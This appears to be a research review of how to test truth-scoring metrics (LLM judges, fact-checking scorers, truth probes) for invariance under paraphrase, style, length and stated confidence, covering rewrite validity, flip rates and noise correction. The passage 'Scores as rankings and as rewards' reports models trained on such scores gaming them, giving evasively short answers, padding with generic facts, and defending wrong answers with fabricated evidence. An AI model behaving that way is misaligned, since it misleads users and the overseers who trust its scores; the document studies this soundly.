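# Invariance testing of truth metrics under paraphrase, style, length and stated confidence

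## What is a truth metric, and what does an invariance test ask of it?

A truth metric is an automated procedure that scores whether a statement or answer is true, correct or supported. People use these metrics because human grading is slow and expensive. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models, graded the models' answers by hand, and then built an automatic grader as a cheaper substitute.

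Anyone who relies on a grader of this kind needs to know what changes its verdicts. An invariance test examines part of this. The tester keeps the truth of a claim fixed, changes only its wording, tone, length or expressed confidence, and checks whether the verdict stays the same.

### How truth metrics reach a verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a model's output. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) gave the judge a question, the answer under test and a reference answer, and the judge returned True or False with a short explanation. They compared three judge models, all now several generations old, with three human annotators on 100 questions from each of three datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One pairing reached 0.93 on short trivia answers. Judges and humans disagreed more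 on TruthfulQA, where one pairing scored 0.78, which counted as substantial agreement.

GPT-judge, the grader for TruthfulQA, was trained on human truth labels and grades answers without a reference answer. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on triples of question, answer and label. About 6,900 triples used reference answers they had written, and another 15,500 or so used model answers labeled by human evaluation. The score is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to "yes" when asked if the answer is true. To test GPT-judge on unfamiliar models, they trained it on all model families but one and tested it on the family left out. They report 90–96% accuracy, though their full results range more widely, down to 80% for answers that GPT-3 gave under a long-form prompt. GPT-judge tended to mark longer and more qualified answers false. For example,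 it marked false a reply that named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in the loch, added "I'm kidding" and then gave the Atlantic salmon.

Long answers contain many claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict fits them badly. Three widely used metrics, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, instead use a language model to break the response into small claims and then check each one against documents from a retriever or a web search, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes. SAFE issues web queries for each fact, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives its precision as the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims, so eight supported out of ten gives 0.8. VeriScore then combines precision with a measure of coverage. A rewrite could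 change such a score because the new wording may split into different claims or may change the verdict on one of them. An invariance test must also keep the evidence fixed, because verdicts depend on which fact source the evaluator receives, as *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) notes from earlier work.

Source-consistency metrics check only whether a given document supports a text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main designs. FactCC is a classifier trained on artificially altered summaries to detect contradictions with the source. SummaC scores how strongly each document sentence supports each summary sentence, then averages the highest scores for each summary sentence. Other metrics generate questions from the summary and check whether the document yields the same answers. MiniCheck, a small specialised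 model, matches GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost. All of these metrics would pass a faithful summary of a false document, so a "correct verdict" has to mean that they correctly judged whether the document supports the text, whether or not the text is true.

A truth probe is a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations at each statement's last token in one layer, and fits a logistic regression to separate the two groups. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests both probes and a related metric, P(True). When the model is asked whether a statement is correct, P(True) is the probability it assigns to "correct" divided by the total probability of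 both options.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained truth classifiers on activations in 2023, and how Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on variations as simple as negation. This raised an early version of the concern behind invariance testing, that the classifiers might have learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well wording alone predicts truth labels. With training on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations, wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.49, while published probes on two Llama-2 models reach 0.97, so those probes had picked up more than surface form. With training on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than", wording alone gives 0.00 and the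 probe on the smaller model gets 0.07. That probe got nearly every answer backwards, as would a rule such as "true if the first number is bigger".

### Scores as rankings and as rewards

LLM judges now assign benchmark scores, help select training data, supply reward signals and inform deployment decisions, as Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) note in *SANE*. If a metric rewards polish, polished systems rank higher and models trained on that metric learn to produce polish. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training on human feedback amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. It also cites a finding that models trained this way learn to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence, which raises human approval and barely changes correctness. Training on truth metrics carries the same danger. When Chen and colleagues optimised for factuality alone,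 the model learned to give much shorter answers, since one safe fact earns the same precision as fifty. Rewarding detail as well allowed a different exploit. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Both exploits show how strongly training favours whatever a score rewards, and it would favour form in the same way if the score gave credit for it. Neither is strictly a failure of invariance, because the claims in those answers really were more accurate.

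### Testing a program without an answer key

Checking a metric directly means comparing its verdicts with the correct ones, which are scarce. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around this problem in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester runs the program twice, the second time with start and end swapped. If the first run returns 34 and the second returns 29, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

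The required link between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes four steps: generate a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check the relation between the results. The relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation indicates a fault. A pass does not establish that the program is correct, because a program that returned 10 for every pair of points would also pass the swap test.

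One relation can be used for any number of tests without labels. Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that his group ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, covering 36 relations. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, but when the group checked 937 of the violations by hand, only around 62% were real. Some of the false alarms arose because a transformation had changed the meaning of the text, which is also a problem for every test of a truth metric. The figures come from older models on ordinary language tasks, so the 18% should not be taken as an estimate for truth metrics.

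### Invariance and directional expectation

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language processing in a toolkit named CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester makes changes that preserve the correct label and expects the same prediction. For example, replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. In a directional expectation test, the tester expects the output to move in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of the tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labelled data. A commercial sentiment model from Google failed 20.8% of the location swaps and 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. A model failed the negative-phrase test only if its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1, so the test already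 had a tolerance, which is an amount of movement that the tester decides in advance to treat as harmless.

The most useful directional test for a truth metric is a sensitivity test, which makes a small change that reverses the correct verdict and checks that the metric's verdict changes too. Gharsallah and colleagues use a graded version. They paraphrase a correct answer about Independence Day in the United States, then corrupt it in four steps. The date of the Declaration moves from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then the year becomes 1781, and by the last version the colonies have won independence from Spain. The paraphrase should score the same as the original, and each corrupted version should score lower than the one before.

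The relation to expect depends on what the metric is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao observe that formatting may be irrelevant to faithfulness but relevant to professionalism, and that extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. They built a system that derives its tests from each scorer's own specification. On faithfulness, its results ranked 11 judge models in nearly the same order as human-labelled data did (a rank correlation of 0.852), while the correlation for a harness with a fixed set of tests was 0.100. The sample of models is small, but the gap is wide. If the metric is meant to measure truth, most of the expected relations are easy to state, because tone, polish and padding are not evidence for anything. Stated confidence is harder to handle, because a speaker who claims to be certain has added a claim about himself.

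### A true claim and a false one

Each row of the example below states the same two claims in a different form. The verdicts are for the claim about the date of the Declaration.

| Version | True claim: sound verdict "true" | False claim: sound verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. | The Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 5 August 1776. |
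| Reworded | 4 July 1776 is the date on which the Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence. | 5 August 1776 is the date on which the Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence. |
| Polished | It was on 4 July 1776 that the Continental Congress adopted that celebrated document, the Declaration of Independence. | It was on 5 August 1776 that the Continental Congress adopted that celebrated document, the Declaration of Independence. |
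| Lengthened | The Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. The body that adopted the Declaration was the Congress, and the date of the adoption was 4 July 1776. | The Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 5 August 1776. The body that adopted the Declaration was the Congress, and the date of the adoption was 5 August 1776. |
| Confidently stated | I am certain that the Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. | I am certain that the Continental Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on 5 August 1776. |

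The invariance test compares the original claim in each column with its four rewrites. This gives eight comparisons, and the metric's verdict should not change in any of them. Suppose a metric returned "true" for the lengthened false claim and the correct verdict for the other nine sentences. Its accuracy would be 90%, and the test would also show that the single error appeared when the claim got longer.

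The false column is needed to detect features that a metric rewards. If a metric gives credit for a confident tone, a true/false verdict on the true claim cannot reveal it, because that verdict was already "true", but the verdict on the false claim can change from "false" to "true". Features that the metric penalizes show up in the true column, where the verdict can change to "false".

Comparing the entries across a row tests sensitivity, since the verdict should change when the date changes. A metric that returned "true" for every input would pass all eight invariance comparisons but fail the sensitivity test in all five rows.

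### Correctness grading and preference judging

The whole table assumes correctness grading, in which the judge decides whether an answer is right. Much of the research on LLM judges has instead studied preference judging, in which the judge decides which of two answers is better overall. Clarity and tone may legitimately count in preference judging, so the expectation of no change no longer applies. For example, a judge is not making a mistake when it prefers an elegant version of a true claim to a clumsy one.

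*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on two kinds of length difference. When answers were expanded with filler, three models favoured the longer response (by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale), one leaned slightly towards the shorter (−0.12) and one was close to neutral (−0.04). When answers were truncated, all five models chose the longer, complete response in 88% to 100% of cases. Preferring a complete answer is good judgement, but preferring filler is a bias that will lead a judge to rank padded answers too high. The filler result doesn't show whether any of the three biased models would mark a false statement true because it was long.

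Some experiments fall between preference judging and grading single answers for correctness. JudgeBench, as Gharsallah and colleagues describe it, presents pairs of responses to hard problems and labels the winner by objective correctness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) draws two of its seven bias tests from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, and the rest from datasets with known right answers, including TruthfulQA for appeals to authority and for confidence. In its formatting test, the wrong answer has equations and step headers and the right one is plain text. A judge that picks the wrong answer may well have let form outweigh truth, and this is stronger evidence than any result on preference data. But the experimenters altered both answers, so a wrong choice doesn't show whether the formatting helped the wrong answer or the plain text hurt the right one.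 The same judge might also mark each answer correctly if it saw them one at a time. Preference judging is therefore a good guide to which features of form to test, but it gives only indirect evidence about truth metrics. Measuring an effect's size, or even its direction, requires grading answers singly for correctness.

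## Which rewrites leave the truth of a claim unchanged?

A changed verdict counts as an error only if the rewrite did not change whether the claim is true. A reader can quickly confirm this in the Declaration example. But a test with thousands of rewrites, most of them written by a language model, will include some that altered the claim, and for those a changed verdict may be correct.

A rewrite preserves truth if the correct verdict under the stated criterion stays the same. The definition includes the criterion because an edit can change the correct verdict under one criterion but not under another. Suppose a source document gives the date of the Declaration but not the place, and a rewrite adds "in Philadelphia". The claim is still true, so a truth metric should keep its verdict, but a source-consistency metric should switch from "supported" to "unsupported". For a metric that counts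 claims, adding a supported claim can also change the correct score, for example from eight out of ten to nine out of eleven.

### Defining an edit by the correct verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when an edit preserves or changes the correct verdict on a text. V(x, c) is the correct verdict on a text x under a criterion c, and T(x) is the text after an edit T. The edit is construct-preserving for c if V(T(x), c) = V(x, c) for every text x in the domain of interest, and construct-changing if the two verdicts differ for every such text. In psychological measurement, a "construct" is the quality that an instrument is supposed to measure. When that quality is truth, a construct-preserving edit always gives a truth-preserving rewrite.

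The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the truth of a claim. The criterion in this study was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", typically changed the length of a sentence by about 3%, yet human annotators agreed that 31 of 32 such edits made the sentence claim too much. When a model rewrote whole sentences in a more formal textbook style, the annotators found the claim unchanged in 54 of 55 cases.

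The words "for every text" make the definition strict. Replacing "big" with "large" is harmless in "a big house" but not in "her big brother", so as a general operation it belongs to neither class. Most kinds of edit are like this, so testers have to check each rewrite instead of approving a whole type in advance.

A rewrite can change what a claim means without changing whether it is true. For example, "Congress adopted the Declaration on 4 July 1776" stays true if the tester cuts the day and month. But the same cut turns the false claim "Congress adopted the Declaration on 5 August 1776" into a true one. Weakening a claim can never make a true claim false, but it can make a false one true. Strengthening carries the opposite risk, of making a true claim false. A rewrite that is safe for both true and false claims must therefore say neither more nor less than the original.

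### Where rewrites go wrong

Replacing a word with a near-synonym is a common way for a rewrite to change a claim's meaning. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators checked 328 paraphrased instructions for AI agents, and 319 (97.3%) kept the original task. None of the failures changed the action or the goal, and the remaining risk came entirely from word choice. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example, in which a model rewrote answers to sound more neutral and scholarly. One answer said that moss and trees are "typically found in a forest", which the model changed to "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". Taxonomy sorts organisms by kind, not habitat, so a judge would have good reason to mark the new sentence down.

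Changes to very small words can also alter a claim's meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to prompt phrasing, found that deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantitative relation ambiguous, and that breaking up "greater than" can change the logic of a question.

Double negation often changes the meaning of a claim in ordinary English, even though two negatives cancel in logic. "The drug is not ineffective" is a weaker claim than "the drug is effective", and "not unlikely" is weaker than "likely". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by instructing the paraphrasing model not to use negations. As a result, the test doesn't measure how a system handles negation, which is where early truth probes failed.

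Shortening a claim can drop a condition. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" is true, but without "at sea level" it is false on a mountain. Chen and colleagues warned their annotators that removing words can broaden a claim. In their example, "results suggest M may reduce noise" becomes "M reduces noise", and a reader who checks only for added content will miss the change. When Xu and colleagues' model shortened the answer about the forest, it dropped the word "typically". This did little harm there, but the same cut would turn "swans are typically white" into a false generalisation. Adding a hedge also changes how strongly a speaker commits to a claim, so Chen and colleagues removed hedging from their list of harmless edits.

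Elaboration can add a claim. One rewrite in the study expanded "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". In an article about engineered aerosols, the added phrase may only specify which aerosols the sentence is about. As a claim about aerosols in general, it is false, because sea salt and desert dust are natural aerosols.

Filler can also assert something, even when it reads as empty. The model that padded the sentences often inserted "as is well known", "as is often observed" and "in practice". A finding from a single experiment may be true without being well known, so adding "as is well known" can add a false claim to a true sentence.

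### Automatic checks

A natural check is to ask whether each version follows from the other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. They ran it in both directions and kept the smaller probability:

score = min(P(rewrite follows from original), P(original follows from rewrite))

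A true claim stays true if the rewrite follows from the original, and a false claim stays false if the original follows from the rewrite. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities means that a high probability in one direction cannot make up for a low one in the other.

The classifier and the threshold are the weak points. Replacing "superb" with "good" in a film review scored 0.74, although good acting need not be superb. Changing "a masterpiece of cinema" to "a masterpiece, despite being a disaster to some" scored 0.78. Both passed easily because Chen and Besenk had set the threshold at only 0.08, so a rewrite can pass even when the classifier gives a 90% chance that one version does not follow from the other. They chose the threshold by looking at how many test failures remained at each setting, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. Human annotators judged that 94.7%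 of the accepted rewrites preserved the correct label, but they also judged many of the rejected ones to be valid. A truth metric needs a stricter standard, because the labels were categories such as positive or negative sentiment, which stay the same when "superb" becomes "good".

Another method is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same, but the model may approve any pair that looks alike. In *perturber*, a software library of 68 text edits, Tran (2026) therefore paired the model's verdict with edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ. A high rate of "same meaning" verdicts is informative only if the edits actually changed the text. The second measure must also be independent of the verdicts. Tran found that similarity between embeddings, the numerical vectors that models use to represent text, added little because it tended to rise and fall with the verdicts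 (a rank correlation of 0.57). Edit distance was less closely related to them (−0.37).

The judge could tell large changes from mild ones, calling the meaning unchanged for 15% of the edits designed to alter content and 67% of those meant to be harmless. But the test corpus had only six inputs, and some of the verdicts are doubtful. For example, the judge accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Edit distance measures only how much the text changed, so the judge alone has to catch small edits that greatly change the meaning, such as "some" to "all".

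Judges can be poor at detecting when a rewrite changes a claim. Chen and colleagues tested a model on edits designed to make a sentence claim more than the original. The model flagged 24.1% of the edits meant to widen what a claim covered and 8.8% of those meant to make it more forceful. Humans had not reviewed all the pairs, so some edits may not have changed anything, but the rates are very low. *Brittlebench* reports a much better result, with its judge and human experts agreeing on 94% of items. Those items were mostly ordinary perturbations of benchmark questions, where a judge can score well by recognising that little has changed, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the judge will catch a missing condition.

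The problem gets worse when one model writes the rewrites, checks them and then serves as the metric under test. If the model misses that dropping "may" changes a claim, it will produce rewrites that drop the word, approve them as equivalent, and return the same verdict on both versions. The test then records perfect invariance where the verdict should have changed. In a sensitivity test, the same failure removes the hard cases, so any judge is tested only on changes that the checking model can already detect. An early version of Chen and colleagues' pipeline kept an edit only if the checking model agreed that it had widened the claim. Chen and colleagues had verified 12 of the more forceful edits, and the model rejected all of them. Each time, it identified the change in wording but classified it as immaterial.

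Chen and colleagues responded by using separate families of models for writing, checking and judging, and by letting people decide the correct verdict. Separate families help, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same errors. Combining several checks also helps. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined entailment filters with model judges. Keeping only the paraphrases that every judge accepted raised agreement with human annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7% on a set of school mathematics problems.

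### Blind human annotation

People are the final authority on whether a claim has changed, but they often disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning, and they said yes in 81.8% of judgments. One annotator reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, so the conclusions of a test with a single annotator could depend heavily on who that annotator was.

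Clear instructions leave annotators less room to disagree. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) had annotators accept a paraphrased question only if it did not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition. Chen and colleagues went further by showing annotators two sentences in random order alongside the evidence, without saying which was the edit or what kind of edit it was. The annotators said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. The researchers mixed rewrites meant to be harmless with rewrites meant to change the claim, so that annotators could not guess the expected answer.

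Three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs. Before collecting any labels, Chen and colleagues decided to exclude as unmeasurable any type of edit on which the annotators' average pairwise agreement fell below 0.75. Overall agreement was 0.852. The results for the edits meant to be harmless are below.

| Type of edit | Pairs | Agreement | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
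| More formal register | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Reordered clauses | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Verbosity padding | 59 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 | 0 |

Of 190 supposedly harmless rewrites, 96 remained after filtering, and almost all of those removed were of the two types that make a sentence longer. Chen and colleagues based the threshold on raw agreement because Cohen's kappa and similar statistics are unreliable when nearly every answer is the same. The formal rewrites had an agreement of 0.976 but a kappa of only 0.324, so a threshold based on kappa would have excluded one of the types with the highest agreement.

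The longer sentences failed for two reasons, the first of which was filler. For 31 of the 46 lengthened sentences in an initial batch (67.4%), a majority of annotators found that the rewrite changed how much the sentence claimed. The model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known" even after three revisions of its instructions. When a simple program rejected any rewrite containing a phrase from a fixed list, the number fell to 5 of 46 (10.9%) in a new batch judged by the same annotators.

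The second reason was that the annotators disagreed about what counts as a change. Agreement on the lengthened sentences hardly moved after the filter (from 0.601 to 0.572), because one annotator still objected to 32 of the 46 and the other two to almost none. They disagreed over phrases like "the artificially designed particles". This annotator had agreed closely with the others on the main batch, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the objections. The instructions had not specified whether describing a thing more precisely changes the claim about it. Chen and colleagues later added a rule that it does not, but they still left the affected edits out of their results. The study used only three annotators and one kind of scientific sentence, so the exact percentages may not apply to other material. Other material will probably present the same difficulty, because it is hard to add words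 to a claim without adding content.

Xu and colleagues asked their annotators a different question and got much more reassuring results. Three graduate students rated 250 pairs in which a model had changed the verbosity of an answer and 250 in which it had changed the tone. They used a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the altered answer was as good as the original. Average ratings for factual consistency were 3.01 for verbosity and 3.02 for tone, and only 2.4% and 2.1% of individual ratings marked the altered answer as worse. For overall quality, the averages were 2.94 and 2.97. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any average within 0.30 of 3 as equivalent, and all eight averages, including these four, fell within that range.

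An average can hide a minority of bad rewrites. If one pair in ten had scored 1 and the rest 3, the mean would have been 2.8, still inside the margin. The low share of "worse" ratings is therefore better evidence than the averages. But a scale from worse to better doesn't record whether a rewrite claims something slightly different. A reader could easily rate an answer containing "as is well known" as equal to the original while agreeing that it asserts more. The check suits the judges in this study, which scored general quality from 1 to 10. For a truth metric, the annotators would have to say whether the rewrite had changed the correct verdict.

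### What faulty rewrites do to published flip rates

The flip rate is the share of items on which a rewrite changes the verdict, and researchers often report it as a measure of bias. Suppose a share q of the rewrites has changed the correct verdict. Let f be the metric's flip rate on the sound rewrites and s its flip rate on the faulty ones. The measured rate is then

(1 − q) × f + q × s

A perfect metric has f = 0 and s = 1, so its measured flip rate equals q. On the first batch of lengthened sentences, a perfect judge of whether claims go beyond their evidence would have shown an apparent length bias of about 67%.

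Faulty rewrites can also cause a test to rank metrics in the wrong order. If 10% of the rewrites are faulty, a good metric that flips on 2% of the sound rewrites and 90% of the faulty ones has a measured flip rate of 10.8%. A worse metric that flips on 5% of the sound rewrites but only 10% of the faulty ones has a measured rate of 5.5%, so it looks about twice as robust.

Evidence from other language tasks suggests that the distortion can be large. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the source of the 62% figure that Terragni reports, checked reported violations by hand and found that faulty transformations of the input were the most common cause of false alarms. Chen and Besenk compared failure rates before and after removing rewrites that failed the entailment check or a fluency check. When the rewrites deleted the most influential word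 from film reviews, filtering reduced a small sentiment classifier's failure rate from 17.57% to 1.71%. When a language model softened or removed key words in news stories, filtering reduced a different classifier's rate only from 18.73% to 14.42%. The filters also discard some valid rewrites, so the filtered rates may be too low. The size of the correction depends on the edit, so no single discount applies to every published flip rate.

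The direction of a flip helps distinguish bias from a correct response. Filler and elaboration add to a claim, and dropping a condition usually broadens it. Any of these changes can make a true claim false, so a metric that switches from "true" to "false" after one may be right. None of them can make a false claim true if it is still part of the text. If a metric rates "Congress adopted the Declaration on 5 August 1776" as false but rates the same sentence as true with "as is well known" in front of it, the second rating is wrong, however careless the rewrite was.

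## How is an invariance test run and scored?

Many metrics give different verdicts on identical input, so a changed verdict may have nothing to do with the rewrite, even when the tester has verified every rewrite. If an LLM judge grades a claim "true" and its rewrite "false", it might also have graded the original claim "false" on a second run. The tester therefore needs to grade the originals twice to learn how often the verdict changes without any rewrite.

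A full test has five steps:

1. Collect claims or answers with known truth values, some true and some false.
2. Grade every original twice, with the same prompt, model version and settings.
3. Grade the verified rewrites in the same way.
4. Compare the verdict on each rewrite with the first verdict on its own original, and compare the two verdicts on the original with each other.
5. Report the results for true and false items separately.

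*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool that loads the items, generates and validates the rewrites, runs the judge and computes the scores. It also generates edits that reverse the correct verdict, so the same run can include a sensitivity test. All the grading should happen at about the same time, since a provider may update a model between runs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of judges that label content safe or unsafe, records the model version and the audit date partly for this reason.

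The fourth step compares the metric's verdicts before and after the rewrite. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) explains that each judge needs its own baseline because judges already lean in different directions on unaltered text, and a shared baseline would mix those leanings with the effect of the edit. The comparison measures only stability, so a metric that is wrong about a claim both before and after the rewrite counts as stable. To check whether the changes made the verdicts better or worse, the tester uses the known truth values.

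### Counting changed verdicts

For n items and two possible verdicts, the basic statistics are:

flip rate = (items whose verdict changes) / n

correct-to-incorrect rate = (items whose verdict changes from right to wrong) / n

incorrect-to-correct rate = (items whose verdict changes from wrong to right) / n

The flip rate is the sum of the other two rates, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them:

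change in accuracy = incorrect-to-correct rate − correct-to-incorrect rate

Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while many verdicts change. EMBER, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), includes a test in which a judge must pick the correct one of two answers. When the experimenters added hedges to both answers, the small model Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts. Of all verdicts, 10.1% went from correct to incorrect and 12.0% from incorrect to correct, so accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, from 77.0% to 78.9%. The 22.1% is a raw flip rate, so it includes any verdicts that would have changed if the same test had been repeated unchanged.

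Pooling true and false items can hide a consistent bias in the same way. Suppose a tester adds a hedge to 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the metric changes its label from "true" to "false" on 15 claims in each group. The pooled results show 15 new errors, 15 corrected errors and no change in overall accuracy, which is also what they could show if the metric changed labels at random. Scoring the groups separately shows that accuracy fell by 15 points on the true claims and rose by 15 points on the false ones. All 30 changes were from "true" to "false", so the metric is penalising hedges.

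The direction of the changes can also help separate bias from noise. When a judge grades the same text twice, a change from "true" to "false" is as likely as the reverse, so the two should roughly balance over many items. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* uses a binomial test to check whether an imbalance is larger than chance would explain. A large imbalance is good evidence that the edit affected the verdicts. Balance is weaker evidence that it had no effect, because an edit can push some items one way and some the other.

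### Changes on plain repetition

Setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose its most probable output, does not always make its verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs. The verdict was the same in all ten runs for 40 of the pairs, and for the other ten, about a third of the comparisons between runs showed a disagreement. The overall winner was the same in every run. Such noise may therefore do little harm to a ranking of two systems, but it matters a great deal in a test that counts changes in individual verdicts.

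Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, defined two rates that make the noise measurable. They used them in CALM, a collection of tests for twelve biases in LLM judges:

consistency rate, CR = share of items with the same verdict when the original is sent again

robustness rate, RR = share of items with the same verdict after the rewrite

The flip rate is 1 − RR, and the rate of change on repetition is 1 − CR. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other to get the excess flip rate:

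E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The invented results below show how much difference the subtraction can make.

| | True claims | False claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Verdicts changed on repetition | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Verdicts changed after the rewrite | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Flip rate | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| Excess flip rate | 0 points | 4 points | 2 points |

The rewrite changed 22 of the 200 verdicts, a flip rate of 11%, but repetition alone changed 18, so the excess is only 2 percentage points. Any effect of the rewrite is confined to the false claims, and four extra changes in 100 could easily be chance. If a second metric always repeats its verdicts exactly and changes 12 of the 200 after the rewrite, its excess is 6 points, three times the first metric's, even though its flip rate is lower, at 6%.

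CALM's results include a case like this. Ye and colleagues replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of language models, and GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts. It also changed 14.4% of its verdicts on the same dataset when nothing had changed, so the excess is about zero. The 14.2% alone would look like a bias towards famous names. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs more random, and reported both rates without subtracting one from the other.

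A judge's verdict on the same input can change by chance from one run to the next. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's earlier verdict does not remove this noise, although *When Noise Fabricates Bias* treats that comparison as sufficient. It is sufficient only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input.

The excess can understate the effect of a rewrite, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the rewrite caused. Let q be the share of verdicts that the rewrite alone would change, and r the share that chance changes. With only two verdicts, an item that changes twice ends up where it started. If the two causes are independent, then

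flip rate = q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)

E = q(1 − 2r)

Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which the rewrite changes 20 of 100 verdicts and chance independently changes 10. Chance undoes about 2 of the rewrite's 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 items, for a total of about 26 flips. Subtracting the 10 changes seen on repetition leaves an excess of about 16, which is below the true effect of 20. If the two causes are not independent, the excess is q − 2s, where q is the share of items the rewrite changes and s is the share that both causes change, so the excess cannot be larger than q.

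This guarantee assumes that chance changes verdicts as often on the rewrites as on the originals. If a rewrite made the metric's verdicts vary more from run to run, the excess would include that added variation. This is still an effect of wording, but it differs from reliably pushing the metric towards the wrong answer. Grading each rewrite several times would distinguish the two effects.

More repetitions also improve the noise estimate, though a few may be enough. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, grading each original six times instead of three changed the estimated noise by at most 0.4 percentage points and the pooled excess by at most 0.8.

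### When does an excess count as a bias?

Lukassen and colleagues re-ran CALM's tests in October 2026 on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Nine of CALM's twelve biases apply to such models, since the other three concern a judge's own reasoning or answers. The team also added three tests of its own. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 original prompts twice. The team generated new citations for the fake-reference test because most of the ones in CALM's released file seemed to belong to other items.

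They used a permutation test to check whether each excess could have arisen by chance. If an added citation has no effect, a prompt with the citation is equivalent to another copy of the original. Suppose an item has three versions with citations. Together with the repeated original, these give four verdicts to compare with the first one. The test picks one of the four at random to treat as the repeat, does the same for every other item, and recalculates the excess. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share in which the excess was at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Shuffling within items ensures that a difficult item is compared only with itself. The team also corrected the p-values for the large number of tests.

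A bootstrap then showed how precise each estimate was. The program sampled items from the test with replacement, keeping each item's altered versions together, and recalculated the excess. It did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Some items have as many as twelve altered versions, and treating those as independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

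Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only if the lower end of this interval is above 5 in 100. If the whole interval is below 5, they conclude that there is no bias by this standard, and if the interval contains 5, the result is unclear. The test with model names produced all three outcomes among the typed decision models:

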